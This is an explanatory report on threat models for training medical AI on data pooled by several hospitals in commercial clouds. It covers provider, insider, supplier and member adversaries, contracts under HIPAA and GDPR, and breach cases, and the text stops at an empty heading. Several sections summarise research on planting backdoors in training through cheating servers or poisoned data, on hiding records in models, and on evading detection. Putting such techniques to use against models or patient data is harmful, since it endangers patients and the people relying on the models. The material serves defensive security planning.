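# Threat Models for Training on Data Pooled by Several Institutions in a Rented Cloud

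## Training one model on many institutions' data in a rented cloud

Pooled training means training one machine-learning model on the combined data of several institutions, gathered in one place. In medicine, the institutions are mostly hospitals and research institutes, and the data are patient records or medical images. The data are usually gathered in a commercial cloud, which is made up of computers that a company, the provider, owns and rents out over the internet. A member institution is a hospital or institute that contributes data, the code supplier is whoever wrote the training software, and an analyst is a researcher with an account on the shared platform. One company may fill several of these roles.

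The provider's machines store everyone's records, the supplier's code trains the model on them, each member can put whatever it likes into the pool, and analysts can look through what the other members contribute. Anyone planning such a project has to work out which of these parties could do harm, and how. The result is a threat model, a written statement of what the project must protect and from whom. It also covers what each adversary can see and change, and what resources it has.

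Some of these pools are already very large. Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software to hospitals, runs one called Cosmos. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) report that Cosmos covers more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems. They trained a family of models called Comet on data from 118 million of those patients. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest model trained on Cosmos, which has about 4.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and whose training data includes 49 million patients under 18. Truveta, a company founded by a group of US health systems, runs a rival pool. Truveta and Knit Health (2026) report that it covers more than 130 million patients, and they list 30 member systems.

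### Why hospitals pool

The oldest reason to pool data is that one hospital sees too few cases of any unusual condition. Rafid Fadul, chief medical officer of ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, made this point when he announced Harbor Health Cloud on 16 November 2026. His example was acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour on the nerve between ear and brain. A single hospital may have only a few relevant scans, he argued, and the others keep theirs in separate archives (Deans, 2026, *ARPA-H backs a national marketplace for hospital scans and pathology slides*). ARPA-H has also committed up to $35 million to a rare-disease collection at the University of North Carolina and Emory University (RARE Daily, 2026).

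Training data needs variety as well as quantity. A model trained on data from only one hospital's patients and scanners may do badly elsewhere, and according to ARPA-H's *Imaging Data Exchange*, the teams that build diagnostic software often cannot get enough representative images to train it well. Pooling written records also helps because people move between hospitals, leaving each with only part of their history. Cosmos matches the parts and merges them into one record.

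Evidence that size itself helps comes mainly from Epic. Waxler and colleagues trained Comet models of 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones, and predictions improved at each step. Across 78 tasks, the models generally matched or beat models built for a single task, though even the largest Comet did worse than the specialised models at predicting diagnoses after treatment for high cholesterol. This is good evidence that a large pool can supply enough data to train a large model. But the study compares small and large models trained on the same pool, so it doesn't show how much any one hospital would lose by training alone.

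### One project, from contract to release

In a hypothetical project, ten hospitals want a model to read chest X-rays. Each contributes 10,000 labelled images to a pool of 100,000. They hire a managed cloud service to train the model, and all ten receive the finished model. If a finding appears in one X-ray in a thousand, each hospital has about ten examples and the pool has about a hundred. The big American pools show what the steps of such a project look like in practice.

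Pooling data starts with an agreement. Under Epic's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025), in the version for practices that join through the North Carolina hospital group ECU Health, a member grants Epic and all other users a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to use its data for purposes that include patient care, research and improving Epic's own software. Outside consultants and vendors can get access only if the pool's governing council recommends it and both Epic and a majority of members agree. The agreement caps Epic's total liability to the member at $100,000.

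Next the hospitals remove whatever identifies patients. For X-rays, this means the names and dates in the file's header and any lettering on the image. How much is removed varies more than the word "de-identified" suggests, depending on who will see the data. Epic's *Cosmos Governance* says that identifiers are removed before any data leave a hospital, and that users can reach only fully de-identified data. The contract specifies that members send a "limited data set", a category in US privacy law that excludes names and other direct identifiers but may keep dates and postcodes. Analysts work on a version without county or postcode, according to Dartmouth's *Data Science Virtual Machine*. Epic therefore appears to receive a more revealing copy than the analysts see.

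When hospitals upload data, someone has to map each hospital's codes and labels onto a shared list, which determines whether "infiltrate" at one site and "possible pneumonia" at another count as the same thing. Cosmos members do this mapping themselves and keep it up to date. According to HealthPartners' *Truveta expands with three new US health system members*, new records, notes and images reach Truveta's researchers every day, so a pool like this can change after someone has checked it.

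The company that signed the contract may not own the disks that hold the data. Epic reserves the right to subcontract the hosting of Cosmos. Truveta's research platform runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Microsoft's *How Truveta is using data and AI to improve patient care*. When the two companies struck their deal in 2021, they declared that "Microsoft has no rights to the Truveta data" (Healthcare IT News, *Truveta, Microsoft form cloud AI partnership with strategic investment*). That settles what Microsoft is allowed to do, but the owner of a machine could still have access to the data, because a processor normally needs them unencrypted while it works on them. The exception is confidential computing, which runs the job in a part of the hardware built to shut the operator out.

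Someone must also choose the code. The Comet team used the published design of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but started from random parameters instead of Qwen2's trained ones. Many imaging projects instead start with a model that someone else has trained, which saves data and computing time but also brings in whatever the earlier training left behind. Even small components that few member hospitals would ever read can affect the model. For the 2026 model, Nagarathnam and colleagues replaced the data loader, the program that feeds records to the model, with one that shuffles them more thoroughly, and the model's error fell measurably.

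Training repeats the same few steps many times. The software draws a small batch of X-rays, the model predicts a label for each, and the software measures how far the predictions are from the hospitals' labels. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. With batches of 100, one pass through the pool takes 1,000 such adjustments, and the average batch contains about ten images from each hospital. Training usually takes many passes. The 2026 Epic model needed about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which helps explain why institutions rent the machines.

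The ten hospitals test the model on further images that they keep out of training. Nagarathnam and colleagues report, for example, that their model scored 0.799 at predicting which adults would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge, against 0.772 for its predecessor, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also ask for further checks on patient subgroups, in new settings and against local conditions. Such scores measure average performance on data that resemble the pool. If a managed service both trains and tests the model, its scores are not an independent check.

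The trained model can then be released in two ways. The hospitals may each receive a file with all the parameters, which nobody can recall once ten hospitals have copies. Or they may send X-rays to a model that stays on the provider's machines and get answers back.

The pooled data are generally kept after the first model is trained. Cosmos analysts take an Epic course, which costs $800 according to Dartmouth, and then log in to a virtual machine (a simulated computer that Epic hosts) with the usual query and programming tools. UC Davis Health tells its researchers that individual records can never leave, and that summary files and images can leave only after Epic staff review them manually. A member that quits loses access, but its data stay so that others can continue and re-check their research. Epic promises to return or destroy the data only if it closes Cosmos.

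### Four ways to divide the work

Outsourced training uses another organisation's machines, and sometimes its code and staff. It has four common arrangements, which differ in who controls the code and who can access the records.

| Arrangement | Who writes the training code | Who can reach the pooled records |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines, members' own code | Member institutions | The members who run the job; the provider, through its control of the machines |
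| Managed training service | Provider | The provider's software, and any of its staff who support the job |
| Third-party code on another company's platform | An outside code supplier | The provider, through the machines; the supplier, through whatever its code does |
| Shared research platform | The platform's operator, or the analysts themselves | The operator, its hosting company, and every analyst, within the platform's limits |

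Renting bare machines gives the members the most control and the most work. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, quotes a research team that plans to store its imaging data and develop its own image-reconstruction models on AWS. HOPPR (2026), a Chicago company, instead offers hospitals and developers a managed service for medical imaging, which includes processors, tools, pretrained models, curated datasets and staff who help adapt the models. The ten hospitals have also bought a managed service, so their provider also supplies their code.

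Third-party code is common because the firms that write medical AI seldom own data centres. The German company Apheris, for instance, runs its software on machines owned by T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. If that software does something wrong, T-Systems may not be to blame, and a contract with T-Systems alone would not help much. Shared research platforms include Cosmos, Truveta's platform, and the one that UK Biobank, the British health study, runs for scientists around the world.

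Real projects mix the four. Epic operates Cosmos as a shared platform, and its staff worked with colleagues at Microsoft Research and Yale to train Comet on the platform's data. Knit Health, a start-up, trains a model of clinical decisions on Truveta's data, so a threat model for that project has to cover Knit, Truveta, Microsoft and 30 health systems.

### The alternative that leaves data at home

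Federated learning does not need a common store of data. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends the resulting parameters to a central server, which merges them and returns the merged model for another round. The records never leave the hospital. Deutsche Telekom says the Apheris system works this way, with training inside each hospital and Apheris combining the results in T-Systems' cloud. Harbor seems to take a similar approach. *Boston Children's, U of Utah land up to $42M for medical AI* (Bruce, 2026) describes it as a platform for research on imaging data that never leaves the hospitals, though Deans notes that the announcement did not specify the terms of participation or who could ask for access. Some groups still pool their data for practical reasons. Federated learning needs capable machines and someone to run them at every site, and Fadul spoke of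 rural hospitals that lack the staff or software to study their own images at scale. It also makes it harder to join one patient's records across hospitals, since no one may see both halves, and to check the whole collection for bad labels. Model updates also contain some information about the records used in training, so members still place some trust in whoever runs the central server.

### What a threat model contains

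A usable threat model has five parts: assets, adversary, goal, knowledge and capability. The assets are what the project has to protect, which for the ten hospitals means the images and the privacy of the people in them, the accuracy of the model's readings, and perhaps the model itself, which they paid for. Computer security traditionally sorts such concerns into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has tampered with the data or the computation) and availability (the system works when people need it). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) applies these categories to AI systems.

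A threat model should identify the adversary exactly, because a cloud company and one dishonest engineer at that company have different powers and different things to lose. It should also state how the adversary behaves, for instance whether it follows the agreed procedure while snooping or breaks the procedure. The adversary's goal might be to read records, make the model miss a certain disease, or get the model without paying for it. Its knowledge is what it has found out, such as the model's design, the other members' data, or the date of the next training run. Its capability is what it can access or change, how often, and at what cost.

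Three attacks come up often. Data poisoning alters training examples or adds false ones to change what the model learns. A backdoor makes a model give an answer the attacker chose when an input contains a secret trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an X-ray. Membership inference uses a model to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

The same attack can be easy for one party and impossible for another, so the capability entry needs numbers. A hospital in the consortium can falsify its own 10,000 images, a tenth of the pool, but not the other 90,000. The cloud provider can alter all 100,000 images, the code, and the finished model's parameters. An outsider who can only send X-rays to the model cannot alter any of these, but may still learn something from its answers. If a paper reports a poisoning attack that succeeds after altering 30,000 images,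 no single hospital could carry it out, but the provider could, as could three hospitals acting together.

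## Deciding whom to trust and with what

The five things to find out about each party are how many images it can alter, what it can read, what it would gain by misbehaving, what it would risk, and with whom it might collude by sharing information or coordinating an attack.

It's best to start by settling what each party can read and change. The hospitals can look this up because it depends on permissions, contracts and hardware. Estimating what a party would gain or risk by misusing its access means guessing at its motives, and these can change when a company gets a new owner or an employee falls into debt. A group that starts with motive may rule out a respectable party before anyone has written down what it could do.

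Each party needs its own row, even if one company fills several roles, and a company's staff need a separate row from the company itself. The table below does this for the ten hospitals. It assumes that the managed service runs on machines without protected hardware, and that the hospitals later give some researchers accounts on the pool.

| Party | Can read | Can change | Might gain | Would risk | Might collude with |
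|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, as a company | All 100,000 images and labels, the code, the model | All of these | Lower costs from skipped work; data for its own products | Its other customers, lawsuits, fines | A member hospital; a government |
| One of its engineers | Whatever the job's permissions reach, possibly everything | The same | Money for records or sabotage; revenge | Job, prosecution | An outside buyer; an analyst |
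| Outside code supplier (of a library or a starting model) | Nothing directly, though its code handles every image | Anything its code touches | Patient data; control over the model's errors | Its business, if anyone traces the fault | A hospital that passes on the finished model |
| Member hospital | Its own 10,000 images and the finished model | Its own 10,000 images | Facts about rivals' patients; a model that fails rivals | Membership, lawsuits, local standing | Other hospitals; the provider |
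| Analyst | De-identified images, as far as the platform allows | Their own queries and files, usually not the pool | Publications; the identity of someone in the data | Account, career | An outsider who holds names to match |
| Outside intruder | Nothing at first, then whatever a stolen account can read | Whatever that account can change | Ransom, resale | Prosecution, if identified | An insider who sells access |

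The provider and one of its engineers may have similar access, but the engineer has much less reason to care about the company's reputation. Reasons for trusting the company may therefore not apply to everyone who works there.

An outside code supplier can obtain training records even if its code runs on a sealed machine. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studies a supplier that never sees the data or the training run, and whose code cannot send messages out. The supplier later gets the finished model, or just permission to query it, and recovers training records that its code hid in the model. All ten hospitals receive a copy of the model, so such a supplier would need to obtain only one copy.

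The row for member hospitals includes those that nobody suspects of fraud, because an intruder could use their accounts to send in bad data. In *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018) describe CalTrain, a system for pooled training in protected hardware. They allow for malicious members, careless members that mislabel their data, and honest members whose computers an attacker has taken over.

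The number of possible threat models grows quickly with the number of parties. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) lists four actors: the cloud platform, the supplier of the model design, the hardware manufacturer and the user. Each may be trustworthy or not, which gives 15 threat models with at least one untrusted actor. The same count for the six parties in the table gives 63, and there are more if the models also specify how untrusted parties behave and whether they cooperate.

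### How far a party will go

Calling a party "untrusted" leaves open what it might do. Cryptographers use more exact terms.

An honest-but-curious party, also called semi-honest or passive, follows the agreed procedure exactly but studies all the data it handles. An honest-but-curious provider would train the X-ray model on the right data and for the right number of steps, but would also look through the images. Aumann and Lindell (2010) argue in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* that this assumption mainly models accidental leaks and suits only parties that "essentially trust each other".

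A malicious party may do anything. It may follow the rules until the last step and then break them, or wreck the project even if doing so harms itself. Protection against malicious parties holds whatever their motives, but it usually requires much more computing and communication.

Aumann and Lindell introduced the covert party to fill the gap between these two. It will cheat in any way it can, but it doesn't want to be caught. They measure protection against such a party with a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. Cheating can still succeed, but if a way of cheating would succeed with probability p, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × p. With ε = 0.5, they would catch a cheat that works 80% of the time in at least 40% of attempts.

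In one two-party protocol, one party prepares ℓ encrypted copies of the computation and the other opens all but one to check them. A party that corrupts one copy escapes this check with probability 1/ℓ. The protocol also splits each input bit into m pieces, which guards against a separate way to cheat. Together these give a deterrence factor of ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)), which is one half when ℓ and m are both 3 and about 0.9 when both are 10. Planners can therefore choose how much extra computation to use for deterrence.

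Whether that deters anyone depends on the stakes. Suppose a sure way of cheating brings a gain G and exposure brings a loss L. If the cheat keeps the gain even when caught, cheating is worthwhile whenever G > εL. At ε = 0.5, the loss must be at least twice the gain to deter it. In Aumann and Lindell's strictest version, a cheat who gets caught learns nothing, so cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − ε)G > εL, and at the same ε a loss equal to the gain is enough to deter it. They compare the weaker version to letting a bank robber keep the money. Pooled training in an ordinary cloud is closer to the weaker version, because a provider that has copied patient records still has them after the hospitals find out.

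An economically rational party departs from the procedure only for money. *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) calls such a provider "malicious but rational". In its example, the provider runs 1,000 rounds of training, bills for 10,000, and returns a model of the right size and shape, so the client can't see the difference. The paper also assumes that a provider that has done the training properly won't then hand over a different model. That makes sense for a provider that only wants to save work, since the work is already done, but one that wanted to plant a backdoor would have good reason to swap the model.

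Sabotage can be a rational business decision if a competitor pays enough for it. A threat model that calls a provider rational should therefore specify where the provider's profit could come from. *OVIG* (2026), which presents a method for auditing outsourced training, considers both a provider that cuts corners to save on computing and one that manipulates the training to insert a backdoor.

### The argument from reputation

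Most research on protecting outsourced training starts from the mildest of these assumptions. *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms* (Sharma and Chen, 2020) surveyed methods for training models on protected data, mainly cryptographic ones, and found that most treat the cloud provider as honest-but-curious. Even the designs that allow for a more active provider assume that the data and the model stay intact during training. Many of the methods also assume that the parties don't collude, and most trust the people who use the data and the finished model. For the ten hospitals, these assumptions would remove the analyst's row from the table and everything in the provider's "can change" column.

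The usual argument for trusting a cloud provider to follow the rules is that its business depends on its reputation. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which concerns private queries to language models in the cloud, argues that a provider has an economic motive to comply because any detected tampering would destroy its customers' trust. The weak point of this argument is that tampering may go undetected.

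In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) tested secure multi-party computation, in which several servers train a model on data that none of them can read alone. They took protocols built for honest-but-curious servers and let one server cheat. When the servers multiplied two hidden numbers, the cheating server could only add an amount of its choice to the result, without seeing either number. That was enough to plant backdoors in simple linear models, and the backdoors worked almost every time on three datasets. Average accuracy never fell by more than 2.3%, so a customer who checked only the test scores would probably not have noticed the attack.

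These attacks ran in a simulation, not on a live system, but they undermine the reputation argument because L may be enormous while ε is close to zero. A provider in an ordinary cloud has an easier job than these servers because it can see the data and the model it alters.

Reputation discourages conspicuous attacks. Jagielski and colleagues also made a model give back training images almost exactly, but the attack cut the model's accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. A covert provider would avoid that attack, but a company about to close or an engineer about to leave might not. It seems reasonable to treat a large provider as covert, with a low ε unless the hospitals can check its work, and to treat its individual staff and anyone who steals their passwords as malicious.

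### Collusion

Two parties that collude can read whatever either can read and change whatever either can change, so their rows in the table merge. The rows also merge when one company fills two roles. The ten hospitals' provider, for example, also writes the training code, so a design that relies on the platform to contain hostile code would give the hospitals little protection.

Some protections fail completely as soon as two parties cooperate. *Panther* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training models on networks of connected records, such as social networks. It splits every secret number x into pieces and spreads them over four servers. In the simplest case, one server holds a random number r and another holds x − r. Neither number reveals anything alone, but their sum is x. Any two of the four servers can rebuild the data, so the records stay private only if no two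 servers combine their pieces.

The cost estimates for Panther use the price of moving data within a single cloud provider, to keep the calculation simple. Moving data between providers generally costs more, but a project that saved money by renting all four servers from one company would give that company every piece.

Collusion can also make a weak attack strong. Jagielski and colleagues had a contributor of poisoned records team up with a cheating server that magnified the effect of those records during training. On a dataset of Texas hospital stays, poisoning alone changed the targeted predictions of a linear model 8% of the time. With the server's help, the attack succeeded every time, and the model's accuracy stayed at 60%. Results for neural networks were more mixed. On a dataset of shopping records, the server's help raised the success rate from 36% to 90% but lowered accuracy from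 54% to 41%, a drop that an ordinary test would reveal.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to catch cheating providers, in which a client gives parts of the same training job to several of them and compares the results. The method depends on some providers being honest and on the dishonest ones neither cooperating nor using the same backdoor. In the main experiment, eight of sixteen simulated providers cheated, and the method identified 99.6% of the cheats. Providers that agreed on one backdoor and the same settings might return matching results, which would count as evidence of honesty.

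A claim that two parties won't collude is easier to believe if they have different owners, answer to different courts and would each lose by helping the other. It is harder to believe if they share a subcontractor or if one is the other's main customer. A paper or tender that assumes no collusion should name the parties and explain why they would not collude.

### What published designs take for granted

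A defence gives no guarantee against the parties its designers chose to trust. Two systems for pooled training, which both give hospitals as an example, have nearly opposite gaps in their protection.

In *Citadel*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2021) don't trust the cloud at all. They run the training in Intel's protected hardware so the provider's operating system cannot read the data. They assume that the institutions supplying the data and the company that owns the model are honest-but-curious. These parties may try to learn private information, and the institutions may collude to obtain the model, but all of them follow the procedure because "they have no incentive to hinder the training".

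Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, describe an incentive to corrupt pooled data. In their example, several banks train a joint model to decide on mortgages, and one of them doctors its own records so that the model links a race or gender with rejection. The other banks then turn those applicants away, and the dishonest bank may gain them as customers. Hospitals that compete for patients could have similar motives, though a hospital that sabotaged a diagnostic model would endanger lives. Hayes and Ohrimenko assume the server can be trusted to run the code faithfully and leak nothing.

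If the ten hospitals used Citadel, the hardware would protect a doctored X-ray just as it protects a genuine one, and the model would learn from both. Hayes and Ohrimenko's training method keeps the model from learning patterns peculiar to one member, but a snooping provider could still read the whole pool. Neither approach alone covers both threats, but a project could combine them, since Hayes and Ohrimenko suggest protected hardware as one way to make the server trustworthy.

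The table sets these two beside the other four.

| Work | Who may misbehave, and how | Whom or what it trusts | What the ten hospitals would still face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues (an attack) | Code supplier: malicious, but sees only the finished model | The platform, which seals off the code and wipes its traces | A provider that reads the pool |
| Gu and colleagues, CalTrain | Members: malicious, careless or hacked | The processor; members' joint check of the code | A provider that sees the labels; attacks on the hardware |
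| Hayes and Ohrimenko | One or more members, colluding, who alter only their own data | The server; the code, after members review it | A provider that reads or tampers |
| Zhao and colleagues, VeriML | Provider: skips work for money. Client: tries to see the model before paying | The client's data; the provider, once it has trained the model properly | A provider that reads the pool; corrupted records |
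| Zhang and colleagues, Citadel | Cloud: reads and tampers. Data owners and model owner: curious only | The processor; standard training software; members' data | Corrupted records; a model owner that extracts patient data |
| Jia and colleagues | Some providers: malicious, working alone | The remaining providers; the client's data and code | Several providers that all read the pool |

Some of the gaps in the last column are easy to overlook. CalTrain encrypts the training records but leaves their labels readable, which for chest X-rays would reveal the diagnoses. It can also trace a wrong prediction back to the records behind it, but members must then hand over those records for the investigation, and a hospital at fault would have the most reason to refuse.

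The approach of Jia and colleagues has a different drawback, since it requires sending the training data to several companies. That does no harm with the public image collections in their experiments, but with patient records, every provider added to help expose tampering is another company that could leak the data.

The security of pooled training can also depend heavily on code review. Hayes and Ohrimenko have each member inspect the training code before sending any data, to stop the attack that Song and colleagues demonstrated. Song and colleagues doubt that this is always possible, since the code may be proprietary and users who aren't experts may not understand it. Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for a full review by showing the institutions only the part of the code that touches their data. They concede that a model owner could in theory still design the model to retain that data,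 and suggest keeping the finished model inside protected hardware or having a neutral body inspect it.

### Designs with several hostile parties

More recent designs account for several hostile parties at once. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) presents CITADEL++, a successor to Citadel whose threat model assumes that "no actor inherently trusts others". In this model, the cloud provider may manipulate the operating system, the company that runs the service may plant backdoors in its own components, and the training code may be written to leak records. An institution may also collude with the model's owner to learn about another institution's patients.

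CITADEL++ has a separate protection for each threat. Hardware keeps out the cloud provider, and the service's code is public so that participants can check it. The training code runs in a sandbox, a closed compartment for suspect programs, with no access to the network. The system adds random noise to the results that leave the sandbox to limit what they reveal about any one patient. The sandbox slowed the training of a transformer, the kind of model behind chatbots, by only 3.6%.

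Chen, Dethise and colleagues assume that the hardware's guarantees hold, although they cite known attacks on such hardware. They also leave it to a separate tool to check whether each dataset is trustworthy, so their design does not protect against a hospital that corrupts its own images. Participants must also rely on an attestation service, which confirms that the protected hardware is genuine and runs the right software. The chip maker or the cloud provider may run that service. If the hospitals chose the provider's service, some of their evidence about the provider would come from the provider itself.

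*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a design for participants who distrust both the infrastructure and one another. It adds a second barrier inside the protected machine, between the participants' programs. This barrier prevents one participant's program from accessing another's data, but it cannot verify that the data are accurate.

The threat model of *zkFL-Health* (2025), a design for federated learning among hospitals, includes a central server that drops or alters hospitals' updates, hospitals that send poisoned updates, and curious parties that try to work out patient data. The server must prove mathematically that it combined the updates correctly, but the paper notes that such proofs don't show that the underlying data are truthful. A signed record of who contributed what, which Allen and colleagues describe as a benefit of training in protected hardware, would at least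 help to identify a hospital that had supplied false data.

A threat model can list many adversaries and still leave unclear what each might do. *A Privacy-Preserving Cloud Architecture for Distributed Machine Learning at Scale* (2025), another design for hospitals, treats the hospitals as honest-but-curious and cloud administrators, operators and vendors as "partially trusted". It adds malicious actors who tamper with the model in "more aggressive scenarios". According to the paper, partially trusted parties cannot reconstruct patient records, but that label doesn't specify whether an administrator might alter the model. A hospital that finds the term "partially trusted" in a tender should ask the bidder which data each administrator can read, which files each can change, and how misuse would be detected.

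## What contracts promise and what incidents show

When a hospital asks a bidder how it will prevent misuse, part of the answer is usually a contract. Health-data law in the United States and Europe requires one and dictates much of what it contains. In the deterrence calculation, these laws raise L, the loss a provider suffers if its misuse is exposed, but do far less to raise ε, the chance of exposure.

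### The American agreement

HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, protects health information that could identify a patient. It binds hospitals and any outside company that handles such information for them, which the law calls a business associate. The two must sign a business associate agreement before any records move. The company promises to use the records only as the agreement allows, keep them secure, hold its subcontractors to the same terms and report breaches. It must also return or destroy the records when the agreement ends, if feasible.

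Guidance published by the US Department of Health and Human Services in 2016 applies these rules to cloud computing. It treats a cloud company as a business associate even if the company stores only encrypted records and has no key. The department reasoned that encryption keeps records secret but does not stop someone from corrupting them or making them unavailable. A company that holds only records de-identified to HIPAA's standard is not a business associate. If the ten hospitals removed identifiers that thoroughly, their provider would have no HIPAA duties to them, and they would depend on whatever else the contract said. The "limited data set" that Cosmos members send to Epic still counts as protected information.

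The guidance also states that HIPAA gives customers no right to inspect a provider's security or see documents about it, so a hospital that wants either has to negotiate for it.

HIPAA fines can reach about $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same rule, which is little to a large cloud company, but individuals who obtain or disclose records in order to sell them can go to prison for up to ten years. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA. The law covers patient information, and a model's parameters don't obviously qualify, so a provider that skipped half the training or altered the finished model would probably be breaking its service contract, not HIPAA.

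### The European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, who handle the data for them. In the ten hospitals' project, the hospitals are the controllers and the provider is a processor. Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor acts only on the controller's documented instructions, brings in subcontractors only with permission, and deletes or returns the data when the service ends. The processor must also submit to audits, which HIPAA does not require. Large providers usually respond by offering certificates from outside auditors. These can show that a company controls who enters its buildings and who holds administrator accounts, but not whether it altered a particular training run.

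A processor that breaks these duties risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If it uses the records for its own purposes, the law treats it as a controller, and the maximum fine for breaching the GDPR's basic principles is twice as high. For a company with a turnover of €200 billion, that maximum is €8 billion. But if the chance of discovery were one in a thousand, the expected fine would be only €8 million, and the company might reasonably expect never to pay it.

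Removing names takes records outside HIPAA more easily than outside the GDPR. Records that somebody can link back to a person through a code are normally still personal data. However, the EU's highest court held in September 2025 that such records may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone.

The newest of the rules, the European Health Data Space regulation, covers researchers who obtain records through national health data access bodies. They must work in a secure processing environment, a platform with individual log-ins and activity logs, and can take out only anonymous results. These provisions apply to most kinds of data from 26 March 2029, and to some others, including genetic data, from 2031. The European Commission has drafted detailed rules for the network that will link the national bodies, and planned to adopt them by the end of 2026,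 according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). Ten hospitals that agree to pool their own X-rays may fall outside the regulation, though they could copy its design.

| Rule | Main duties | What it punishes | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA's business associate agreement | Use records only as agreed; secure them; report breaches | Misuse or careless handling of identifiable records | Theft with a valid password; a tampered model |
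| GDPR, Article 28 | Follow documented instructions; accept audits; delete or return data | The same, with fines tied to turnover | Secret copying; a foreign order to disclose |
| European Health Data Space | Work in a secure environment; take out only anonymous results | Removing personal data; trying to identify people | Someone lending their log-in; a dishonest operator |

### Disclosure ordered by a government

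A contract cannot override a law that binds the provider. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a company subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in its control when it receives a valid order, even if the data are stored in Europe. HIPAA agreements allow disclosures that the law requires. The GDPR recognises a foreign court's order only if it rests on an international agreement such as a treaty. An American provider in Europe could therefore receive a US order that the GDPR prohibits it from obeying.

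France has argued about this since 2020, when its Health Data Hub, a state platform that gives researchers access to national health records, began using Microsoft's Azure cloud. Opponents asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to stop it. In October 2020 the court accepted that it could not rule out American requests for the data, but it let the work continue with extra safeguards. The government said it would move the platform, but years later it had not. A 2024 law required state bodies to keep especially sensitive data with hosts that foreign authorities cannot reach. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told a Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French consent. He added that this had never happened. That year the government also began looking for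 a European replacement.

The French dispute concerns what Microsoft could be forced to do, not anything it is known to have done, but it is still a reason to list a government as a separate adversary. A provider's reputation offers no protection, because obeying a lawful order is not cheating and the provider may not be free to tell its customers. A provider that holds only encrypted data and no key cannot hand over anything readable, but it also cannot run ordinary training on that data. To train, the hospitals would need either a provider outside the foreign government's reach or confidential computing.

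### Oracle Health, 2025

Oracle bought the patient-record supplier Cerner in 2022 and renamed it Oracle Health. Three years later it was still moving hospitals' records from Cerner's old servers to its own cloud. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle Health server breach leads to hospital extortions, reports say*, which drew on Oracle's notices to customers, someone used customer credentials to enter the old servers sometime after 22 January 2025 and copied data to a remote machine. Oracle learned of this on 20 February. An attacker then demanded millions in cryptocurrency from hospitals and set up websites about the breach to pressure them.

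These servers exposed hospitals in much the same way as a training pool would. One company held many hospitals' records, some of them in a system it was about to retire. An intruder with a working password did not have to break the encryption, because a storage system decrypts files for any login it accepts.

After the theft, Oracle told the hospitals that they had to decide whether it was a breach under HIPAA and write to their own patients. It offered to help identify the people affected, pay for credit monitoring and supply a template letter. This division of duties is close to HIPAA's default, under which a business associate must tell the hospital within 60 days at most and the hospital must tell patients. Customers complained that Oracle would discuss the breach only by telephone.

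Becker's Hospital Review's *13 health systems affected by Oracle Health data breach* (2026) lists the systems that, as of 5 January 2026, had reported being affected, from AdventHealth in Florida to LifeBridge Health in Baltimore. It puts the number of hospitals in the dozens but does not count patients. Oracle had asked its customers to delay telling patients during the investigation, and some customers were still sending notices almost a year after the theft.

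This is a reason for the ten hospitals to put notification in the contract. They could require the provider to report any suspected intrusion in writing within days, identify whose images the intruder reached, and pay for the notification letters. They should also ask about old copies, because a pool that moves to a new platform may leave a complete set of records on machines that nobody is watching closely.

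### UK Biobank, 2026

UK Biobank is a single study, not a pool formed by hospitals, but its Research Analysis Platform looks much like the shared platforms that hospitals use. The study recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, and their health records, scans and genomes are available to approved researchers. According to UK Biobank, the software company DNAnexus runs the platform and Amazon Web Services hosts the data.

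On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed the charity UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff went through more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download, but three appeared to offer volunteers' individual records. Murray (2026) told MPs in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that at least one of the three seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The records had no names or addresses. They could include sex, month and year of birth, social circumstances, habits and measurements from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

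#### How the records got out

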